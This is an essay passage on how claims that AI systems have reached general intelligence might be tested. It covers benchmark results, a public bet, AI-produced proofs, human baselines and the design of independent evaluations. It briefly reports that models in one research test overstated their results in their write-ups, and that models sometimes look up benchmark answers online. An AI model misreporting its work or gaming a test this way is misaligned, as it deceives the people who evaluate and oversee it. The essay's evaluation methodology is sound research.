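Quattrociocchi and colleagues give a better example, a comparison of how people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident answers. Testers can find this weakness without knowing how the models work internally, by including cases where the right answer is "I can't tell". The example therefore supports improving tests of behaviour more than it supports rejecting behaviour as evidence.

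Another objection is that we understand language models better than we understand people, because engineers built the models and trained them to predict the next piece of text. But we can't infer everything a model can do from its training objective, just as we couldn't infer that people can do algebra from knowing that natural selection favored survival and reproduction.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the original meaning of AGI. They take that meaning to be robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and they say economic definitions later diluted it too. But Gubrud's 1997 definition already referred to work in industrial and military operations. And when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Semafor reported that the physicist who invented the term, evidently Gubrud, had recently said that AGI was already here.

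Some of their evidence is now out of date. Early in 2026 they could dismiss AI's proofs of open problems as known techniques rapidly recombined and applied to questions that were sometimes obscure rather than deep, but that description does not fit later results.

### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we’re there", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. But Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

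In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman said he thought one of three generations of model would cross most people's threshold for general intelligence: "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model". It is hard to imagine a test result for Astra that would refute this claim.

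He came close to offering a criterion when he told Stratechery that what matters is whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs. He considers it a detail whether the memory is stored in the network's weights or in notes the system writes for itself. Testers could check for this ability by teaching a system a user's habits and seeing whether it still followed them a week later. The benchmark scores released with the launch covered mathematics, games and computer work, and don't measure whether the system can learn from its user.

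Some of those numbers changed after publication. Forlini, a Fortune reporter, compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post and found five changed figures, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra's rate of invented facts went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The changes may only be corrections, but anyone who cited the 2% was left with a figure that OpenAI no longer reported.

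Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived" on X on 6 September, in reply to the head of Crusoe, the firm that built the data centre. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in the company in February. Fortune (2026) reports that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, and Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus's complaint that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions".

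Huang could be right despite the incentive, but his opinion adds little to whatever evidence he had, and the only evidence he presented was the size of the training run. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) describes his earlier claim, in March, that AGI had already been achieved. He based that claim on whether an AI could build a billion-dollar company, and if he was right then, AGI existed before Astra.

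Information Age reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", while conceding that it was "sort of" here.

### Comparing Astra with proposed tests

On 10 September, AGI Society, the research association behind the annual AGI conference, released a comparison of Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed over the years. It used these tests because it found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. It noted that the field has no generally accepted test.

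Astra had direct results on some of the newer tests. ARC Prize had run it on ARC-AGI-3, where its score depended heavily on the harness. OpenAI had published its own figures for other skills, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. For two of the older proposals, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the comparison lists only evidence from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed dimensions of intelligence.

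A language model can't attempt some of the older proposed tests by itself. In the coffee test, for example, a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The lack of a result on this test isn't evidence about Astra's reasoning, but it does count against a claim that Astra has matched people at everything.

The direct results fit quite well with a narrower description of Astra, as a system that excels at problems with clear rules and definite answers but is less dependable at longer, messier jobs. Such a system would score nearly perfectly in mathematics and games but much lower on automating business software, where Astra scored 41.4%. The pattern doesn't prove that this description is right, because the benchmarks differ in difficulty as well as in kind. Astra may have scored lower on business software simply because that test was harder.

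ARC Prize, whose benchmark supplied the most quoted number, called the result a major milestone but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the benchmark measures one part of intelligence and that he was confident Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Astra did make such mistakes on Google's exam of easy questions, published that November, but no eight-year-olds took the exam for comparison.

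By mid-November, ARC Prize listed models from Google and Anthropic with scores above 97%. Anyone who thinks Astra's score on the games made it AGI would therefore have to accept that three companies had AGI within about ten weeks.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet, with its own judges, on whether AI will manage at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. In December 2024, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet that it would, and Marcus bet that it wouldn't. If Brundage loses, $20,000 goes to charity, and if Marcus loses, $2,000 does. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

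They describe four of the tasks as ones ordinary adults can be expected to do, two as expert work, and four as the limit of what the most accomplished people can do. The grouping below follows the order of their list.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, laugh in the right places and explain the plot twist; answer searching questions about a new novel; write newspaper-quality obituaries without inventing anything; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
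| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most accomplished people | Write a Pulitzer-quality book; write an Oscar-quality screenplay; make a Nobel-quality discovery; turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check |

This is a severe test, because a system that did everything in the first two rows would have six successes and still need two from the bottom row. Almost no human would pass. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts. The objection is fair if people treat failure as proof that a system isn't generally intelligent, but Marcus and Brundage claimed only that success would be strong evidence, which a demanding test can provide.

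When Astra came out, Marcus said he would like to see it try the ten tasks, and that as far as he knew no AI had yet succeeded on any of them (quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*). His assessment now looks too pessimistic for at least two of the tasks. Astra learned ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people, though the games are much simpler than most commercial ones. OpenAI's systems have also produced a great many proofs in checkable form, but this isn't quite the task in the bet, whose amended terms suggest 20 published papers from different areas of mathematics and 20 successes. No panel of judges has ruled on either task.

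The bet sets two conditions that public claims about Astra lacked. It limits the resources used on each task, with a suggested cap of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. It also allows some tailoring but rules out a collection of ten completely separate systems, because otherwise a chess program, a translation program and eight other specialized programs could count as one general intelligence.

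### Superhuman mathematics

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For example, four points can form five such pairs if they are the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side and have sides one unit long. Erdős thought that for large numbers of points, the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the model's proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

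On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. The same day it released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the construction in the proof is completely new. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859.

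These are some of the greatest achievements in the history of mathematics, and they rule out two narrow explanations. The systems can't have copied the answers, because none existed, and a completely new construction is hard to describe as a rapid search through existing techniques.

The October release also improves on the method of *Sparks*, because the number of attempts is known. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it made progress on about 9% of them. That rate is astonishing for unsolved research problems, although the model made no progress on most of them.

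A different narrow explanation is still possible. Mathematics may suit these systems unusually well because a computer can check a proof, which helps in training a model and in discarding its failed attempts. If so, results should be extraordinary wherever checks are quick, easy and reliable, and weaker elsewhere. The poor results on METR's two judgement tasks fit the prediction of weaker results where such checks are missing.

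Someone who believes in a deeper general ability can reply that inventing a proof takes planning, abstraction and persistence, which are useful almost everywhere. This is probably partly true, but human experience gives little reason to expect perfect transfer. A great mathematician who moves into hotel management brings strong reasoning skills but still has to learn the trade, and their theorems wouldn't show that they can run a hotel.

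The mathematical results are very strong evidence of superhuman ability in mathematics and good evidence that these systems can find new ideas, but they are weak evidence of superintelligence, which isn't limited to one field.

### One company, many systems

Different systems achieved these feats, so combining them with Astra's scores does not show that OpenAI has one machine that can do all of them.

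| Achievement | System |
|---|---|
| Passing as human in five-minute chats | GPT-4.5, with a persona |
| Disproving the unit distance conjecture | An internal model |
| Solving the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow | An internal model stronger than Astra |
| Putting that solution into checkable form and verifying it | GPT-6 Astra |
| Learning ARC-AGI-3's games with human efficiency | GPT-6 Astra |
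| Writing the 722 manuscripts | An unreleased model |

OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result within days of the claims about Astra. AGI Society notes that the result was evidence of what OpenAI could build, but that Astra had not found the proof.

Suppose one sister swims for her country, another plays the violin professionally and a third speaks Arabic. The family is remarkable, but none of the sisters has all three skills. A combined list of their achievements also hides their weaknesses, because for each task it includes only the sister who is good at it.

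One reasonable reply is that newer models usually keep the abilities of older ones, so if GPT-4.5 could pass as human, Astra probably can too. This is often a fair guess, but developers train each model for different purposes, and a capable model can do badly at imitation, as GPT-4o did when it scored below ELIZA. Another reasonable reply is that OpenAI could put all its models behind one harness that sends each task to the right one. That would be a single system, but a new one, so somebody would have to test whether it chose the right model and could handle a job that needed two of the abilities at once.

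Claims about unreleased models are even harder to assess. The day before Astra's release, Altman told Axios (2026) that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon", and asked people to take the company's word for it. The October proofs suggest he had good reason to say this. But a published proof only lets outsiders check one thing that an internal model did. They would also need to look for things the model can't do, because a claim of superintelligence depends on there being hardly any.

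### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI looked for such a limit in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026. It asked models to invent an AI training method as good as one that human researchers had recently devised and the models had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 60 to 80, the models' methods would have raised it to 63 and 60.4. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

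Experiments can show whether a training method works, but each one requires training a model, which takes far more time and money than checking a line of a proof. The narrow explanation of the mathematical results therefore predicts roughly what Epoch AI found. The overstated reports also fit this explanation, because there was no equivalent of a proof checker to reject an exaggerated claim and a person had to notice it.

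The comparison is rather demanding, however, because the human method was chosen as an example of an idea that worked and that its inventors thought worth publishing. Most researchers given the same goal and budget would presumably not have matched it either. The test shows that the models fell well short of successful human research, which is a higher standard than what a typical researcher produces in a week.

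Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results mix invention with recall. Either remembering the method or getting better at research would explain the improvement. Distinguishing between the two would require a test based on a method published after the newer models' training ended.

The results also don't show that any one AI can prove the Unique Games Conjecture but can't invent a training method, because Epoch AI's figures are for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and neither of them wrote the October proofs. Successes and failures by different systems can't be combined to establish the strengths or weaknesses of any one system.

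## How should a claim of general intelligence be tested?

Suppose the company that sells the wholesaler its assistant announces that the latest version is AGI. If the assistant does well on a benchmark, the company can cite the score. If it does badly, the company can say that the benchmark measured the wrong thing. A fair test has to close off the second reply before anyone knows the result. It could have seven steps:

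1. State the definition of AGI and the result that would refute the claim.
2. Fix the system, its tools and its budget.
3. Draw the tasks from a described population.
4. Keep the tasks private until the test.
5. Give the same tasks to people.
6. Report a separate score for each ability, with its uncertainty.
7. Let outsiders run the test.

Governments have published advice on most of these steps, but for testing more modest claims. The main document is *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It covers automatically graded tests but not AI agents or the interpretation of results, so a test of AGI has to go further. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a similar draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

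### Before the test

The Network asks testers to define exactly what they are measuring, and what they have left out, before they run any tests. It also recommends preregistration, which means agreeing on the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before work with the model begins.

The company's claim might then become: "On each of ten kinds of office work, the assistant does at least as well as the median adult with a secondary education. If it falls clearly below the median on any of the ten, the claim is false." The company may propose different wording, but it has to do so now.

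The second step is to fix what the testers will run. For example, *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes Epoch AI's tests on unsolved mathematics problems, in which each model gets a Python tool, a command line and web search. The model has four attempts at each problem and can write up to a million tokens per attempt. The Network would also specify the model's exact version, reasoning effort, safety filters and the provider whose computers run it, because the same model can perform noticeably worse with a different provider.

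Testers can still look for settings that suit the system, as long as they use tasks outside the final test. The Network suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. Out of 200 tasks, that might mean 4, 150 and 46. A score of 50% on 46 tasks has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is far too wide for a claim about AGI. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and for such a claim it would be better to write many more tasks for the final test.

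### Choosing the tasks

A score on 300 office tasks matters only if it indicates how well the system would do on office tasks outside the test. Bean and colleagues therefore recommend drawing items at random from a described population, or from each part of it. Only 17% of the benchmarks they reviewed used any random sampling. One of their examples is AIME, a mathematics contest whose problems use easy numbers because calculators are banned. A good score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers.

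The assistant's testers could list the kinds of work offices do, collect real tasks of each kind, and pick 30 from each at random. The company could object to the list before the selection but couldn't remove a task after seeing the assistant fail it.

Burnell et al. and Bean et al. recommend held-out items, which are more important when the system has web access. The Network warns that models sometimes search for a benchmark's answers online, and advises switching off the internet where a task doesn't need it. But an assistant marketed for its connections has to be tested with them on. Testers can instead write new tasks and check the record of what the assistant read.

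Outsiders could not judge a test if every question were secret, so some testers publish a sample. Kelly and colleagues released 112 of the 544 questions in *Humanity's First Exam* and kept the other 432 private.

### Which people?

The meaning of "human-level" depends on whose scores are used for comparison. *VISTA* (2026), the paper on the harness of that name, lists its human baselines. For one set of games, the baseline was the median score of players from a pool of 106 people recruited online. For some visual puzzles, it was the average score of 16 graduates, and for the GameWorld benchmark, it was the score of one person, the novice of two computer science students.

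Many benchmark reports give even less detail about their human scores. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 reports on benchmarks made up of questions about pictures. About half had no human score, and another 28% gave one without the number of participants. Only one report mentioned a time limit.

Kang and colleagues showed that the conditions under which people are tested can change how AI models compare with them. They gave people 960 picture questions, each with two possible answers, under four sets of conditions. People who saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question got 66.9% right. People who read the question first and looked at the picture for as long as they liked got 81.0%. Of 20 models given the same questions, 13 beat the first group and six beat the second.

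The second condition is the fairer comparison because a model also has the question while it processes the picture. Kang and colleagues recommend it as the standard, but they don't treat it as the limit of human ability. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, people scored 60.6% in that condition, while the benchmark's makers had reported 98.95%. The two figures come from different sets of questions and answer options, but a fixed screen with no zoom probably explains much of the gap.

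Human scores also depend on pay and permitted tools. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes a study that paid people ten cents for each correct answer, checked that they were paying attention, allowed calculators and tried to block AI help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) paid £15 an hour and let people use AI tools, provided they didn't rely on them entirely. Both designs are reasonable for their purposes, but "human" scores from the second partly reflect what the AI tools can do.

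Experts may also need time to prepare. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in AI research, paid 24 specialists to read up on their field for 4 to 16 hours. At least two of them then attempted each task with the same time, computing power and AI coding assistant as the systems under test. The human score was the best attempt, a stricter standard than the average expert's.

Mathematicians' results on FrontierMath show that the conclusion can depend on the comparison. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 competition in which about 40 strong mathematics students and specialists formed eight teams. The teams had 4.5 hours for 23 problems, with internet access but no generative AI. First prize was $1,000, and participants who won no prize received $150. OpenAI's o4-mini, which newer models have long since surpassed, solved five problems, or 22%.

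| Human comparison | Score | Result for o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | Slightly ahead |
| Best team | 26% | One problem behind |
| Problems that at least one team solved | 35% | Three problems behind |

An average adult would probably have solved none of these problems, so o4-mini was also far above "human level" by that standard. The last row gives people eight attempts at each problem and the model only one, while the first row understates people's ability because no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects. The teams might also have done better with more time. Survey respondents had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while the model took 5 to 20 minutes on each.

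A claim of general intelligence has to be defined before it is tested, because the definition determines which people the system should be compared with. A system claimed to match an educated adult should be compared with a broad sample of adults, and one claimed to replace professionals should be compared with professionals working in their own field. A system claimed to be superintelligent should be compared with organised teams that have good tools and enough time, because that is how people do their best work. It is best to test several groups and report their results separately, as *AwarenessBench* (2026) did with school pupils, doctoral students and engineers, though 12 people in each group is too few to estimate percentiles with much precision.

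Testers can also bias the comparison by choosing questions after seeing how people did. Kelly and colleagues first collected 315 questions, which people answered correctly 80.3% of the time. They then removed flawed questions, which is good practice, but also questions that too many people got wrong. On the 136 original questions they kept, people were right 91% of the time. Selecting questions this way suits a test of whether models fail at easy things, but it would be unfair in a test of whether models match people.

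*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to state any differences between the human test and the AI test. The same rule would help in testing claims of general intelligence.

Testers can only check a claim that a system is as capable as a person by testing people too. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), some researchers argue in a Science article against asking whether AI can imitate, match or replace a person. That may be good advice for deciding what to build, but anyone who claims a system is as capable as a person has already made the comparison.

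### Reporting the result

Burnell and colleagues recommend a profile, with uncertainty around every score. The Network recommends repeated trials and a published margin of error.

Repeating a test removes only some of the uncertainty in its score. Suppose the assistant always succeeds at 25 of 50 tasks and always fails the rest. It would score exactly 50% on every run, even if testers ran it 100 times. But if they drew 50 new tasks from the same population, the score would typically move by about seven points. NIST has used 22 models and three benchmarks to test a statistical method that estimates accuracy on the wider population of tasks.

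A claim that covers ten abilities also needs accurate tests of all ten. If each test gives a good enough system a 90% chance of passing, and the chances are independent, the system will pass all ten only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Testers can reduce these wrong failures by making each test longer, or by counting a failure only when the score is clearly below the human median. They should decide this before the test, because otherwise the company making the claim will ask for these changes afterwards.

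### Testing a claim about connected sources

Suppose the company says its assistant is general because it can use hundreds of data sources. A single high score can't show whether the ability lies in the model or in the sources. Bean and colleagues advise testers to measure component skills separately. Testers could apply this advice to connected sources by changing the system in four ways.

The first is an ablation, in which testers remove a source and run the same tasks again. *SciPredict* (2026) made the equivalent comparison with people by having scientists predict the results of experiments before and after receiving background information.

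The second change is to replace the source with an unfamiliar one that holds the same facts. If the assistant uses a customs database, for example, testers can copy its contents into a new one with different tables, unexplained column names and no instructions. A skilled clerk should also try the new database, to confirm that a person can still find the answers.

Testers can also plant a conflict between sources. The database might give a duty of 4% while a later government notice gives 6%. The system should be able to resolve some conflicts from the dates, but others should be impossible to resolve, so that the right answer is "I can't tell". The test also needs tasks with no conflict, because otherwise a system could do well by doubting everything.

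The last change is to give the same connections to a weaker model. Suppose testers ask two models 1,000 questions about import rules, and the models learned some of those rules in training. The first two rows below show the basic comparison, and the last two show one possible result of the other changes. All the figures are invented.

| Condition | Strong model | Weak model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
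| No source | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Familiar database | 85% | 80% | 5 points |
| Unfamiliar database, same facts | 75% | 35% | 40 points |
| Familiar database, planted conflicts | 70% | 45% | 25 points |

Connecting the database cuts the gap between the models from 20 points to 5. With the same connection, the much weaker model scores 80% on these questions, compared with the strong system's 85%. If the company offers the 85% as evidence of AGI, it has to explain why the 80% isn't almost equally good evidence. A customer who only needs answers about import rules might sensibly buy the cheaper model.

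Without the database, the strong model gets 60% of the questions wrong and the weak one 80%. With it, they get 15% and 20% wrong. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 5, but the strong model makes a quarter fewer mistakes in both cases. By that measure its lead hasn't changed, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the weak model has become almost as intelligent as the strong one. Scores also bunch together near the top of a test, where a better model has little room to score higher, especially if some of the official answers are wrong.

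The result also doesn't show how the models would perform with another source. In the third row, the familiar labels are gone and the gap grows to 40 points, because only the strong model can work out what the columns mean. That would be evidence of general ability that the test with the familiar database did not reveal. If both models had instead fallen to 35%, the result would have weakened the company's claim.

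The number of questions also matters. With 1,000 questions, the 15-point change in the gap has a margin of error of about five points. With 100 questions, the margin would be about 16 points, so the change could be due to chance.

### The Turing-AGI Test

All these designs need tasks prepared in advance. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, thinks that is a mistake. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a judge sets work that the test subject doesn't know about beforehand.

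The subject is either an AI or a skilled professional. Both get a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and Zoom. The judge designs an experience lasting several days. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled professional.

Ng argues that developers end up tuning their models to any published test, at least indirectly, and that a fixed test covers only a small part of intelligence. A judge, by contrast, can ask for anything. Ng also wants to avoid a weakness of the original Turing test. Programs in the Loebner Prize, a contest based on that test, needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges.

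The training period is the best part of the proposal because the system has to learn a job from instruction and correction, as a new employee does. Most benchmarks measure what a system can already do. The test also gives people and machines the same tools.

The pass rule is much weaker. Ng describes AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, but a system that learns call-centre work has shown only that it can learn that job. He doesn't say how many jobs it must do, or how many judges must agree. Even if a system passed 20 out of 20 jobs drawn at random, it might still fail up to about 14% of the jobs in the population, at 95% confidence. With 60 out of 60, that figure falls to about 5%.

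Judges are also unreliable. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews more than a century of evidence. In 1912 and 1913, researchers found that teachers marking identical exam papers could differ by dozens of points. In a recent study, 28 people graded computing work using the same marking guide. They hardly agreed with each other, and were inconsistent even when they re-marked the same work. In one set of British medical exams, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. A machine could therefore pass a test of general intelligence because the judge was lenient and the job was easy.

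Fixed tests have the opposite strengths. Everyone gets the same tasks and the same marking, so researchers can compare systems and repeat the results, but developers can prepare for the tests. The two approaches combine quite well. Judges could write several hundred multi-day jobs and keep them secret. Testers would pick some at random and give them to both the AI and skilled people, and several judges would grade the work without knowing who did it. Testers would have to delay passing on the AI's work, because a report that would take a person three days would be recognizable as the AI's if it arrived in ten minutes.

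### What it would cost

The import-rules test needs two models, four conditions and 1,000 questions. With four attempts at each question, that comes to 32,000 runs. They would cost $3,200 at ten cents each, but $160,000 at $5 each, a plausible price for long tasks.

Hiring people costs more. If three professionals each did 60 three-day jobs at $400 a day, their wages would come to $216,000, not counting the judges' pay. That is a lot for a university, but a company whose valuation depends on the claim could easily afford it.

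Testers with less money can start with the tests they expect the system to fail. One clear failure is enough to refute a claim that a system matches people at everything, so a good test of long-term memory might disprove the claim before anyone pays for the other nine tests. This saves no money if the system keeps passing. The UK AI Security Institute summarises related advice from France's evaluation institute that testers short of resources should first work out which decision the result will inform.

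### Keeping the test secret

When a test is private, the public has to trust whoever holds the questions. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, suggest hiding the questions and answers but publishing what the test measures and the evidence that it does so. The College Board already does this with the SAT, a US university entrance exam. It keeps questions that are still in use secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

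AI tests are harder to keep secret than exams for people. A student can't remember a whole exam, but a developer could record every question that testers send to a model running on its computers. The company being tested may therefore have seen a "private" benchmark. The safest course is to treat a question as public once it has been sent to a model on someone else's computers, and to keep enough unused questions for the next claim. This makes testing more expensive, because someone has to keep writing new questions.

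### Who should run it?

Developers still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Of the 519 evaluations in them, 68% were internal. Some outside evaluators received money from the developers whose models they helped assess.

FrontierMath shows what can go wrong. OpenAI secretly funded the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI also owned the 300 questions it commissioned and had the solutions to all except a planned holdout of 50. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement.

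Even so, Epoch AI was free to test any company's model and publish the results, and it can use the holdout to check for an unfair advantage. If a model did much better on the questions whose solutions OpenAI had than on the holdout, that would be a warning sign. Epoch AI now publishes a list of its larger engagements, which lets readers allow for conflicts of interest but doesn't remove them. The 2026 list includes work for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

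Governments could run the tests instead. Defense One (2026) describes a voluntary NIST programme that tests models on data they haven't seen. Its first tests cover image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, which is far narrower than general intelligence. Governments also aren't neutral about their own countries' leading AI companies.

Another proposal, in Tech Policy Press, would have the leading AI companies pay into a common fund for independent assessments. Evaluators would no longer depend on one developer for funding, but their money would still come from the industry. The article suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, should set up the fund, which seems a poor choice if the aim is independence.

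The terms of the contract probably matter more than who pays. The company should pay the same amount whether its system passes or fails. It shouldn't choose the evaluator, see the tasks early or be able to stop publication. A second team, preferably one that expects the claim to be false, should hold enough unused tasks to run the test again.
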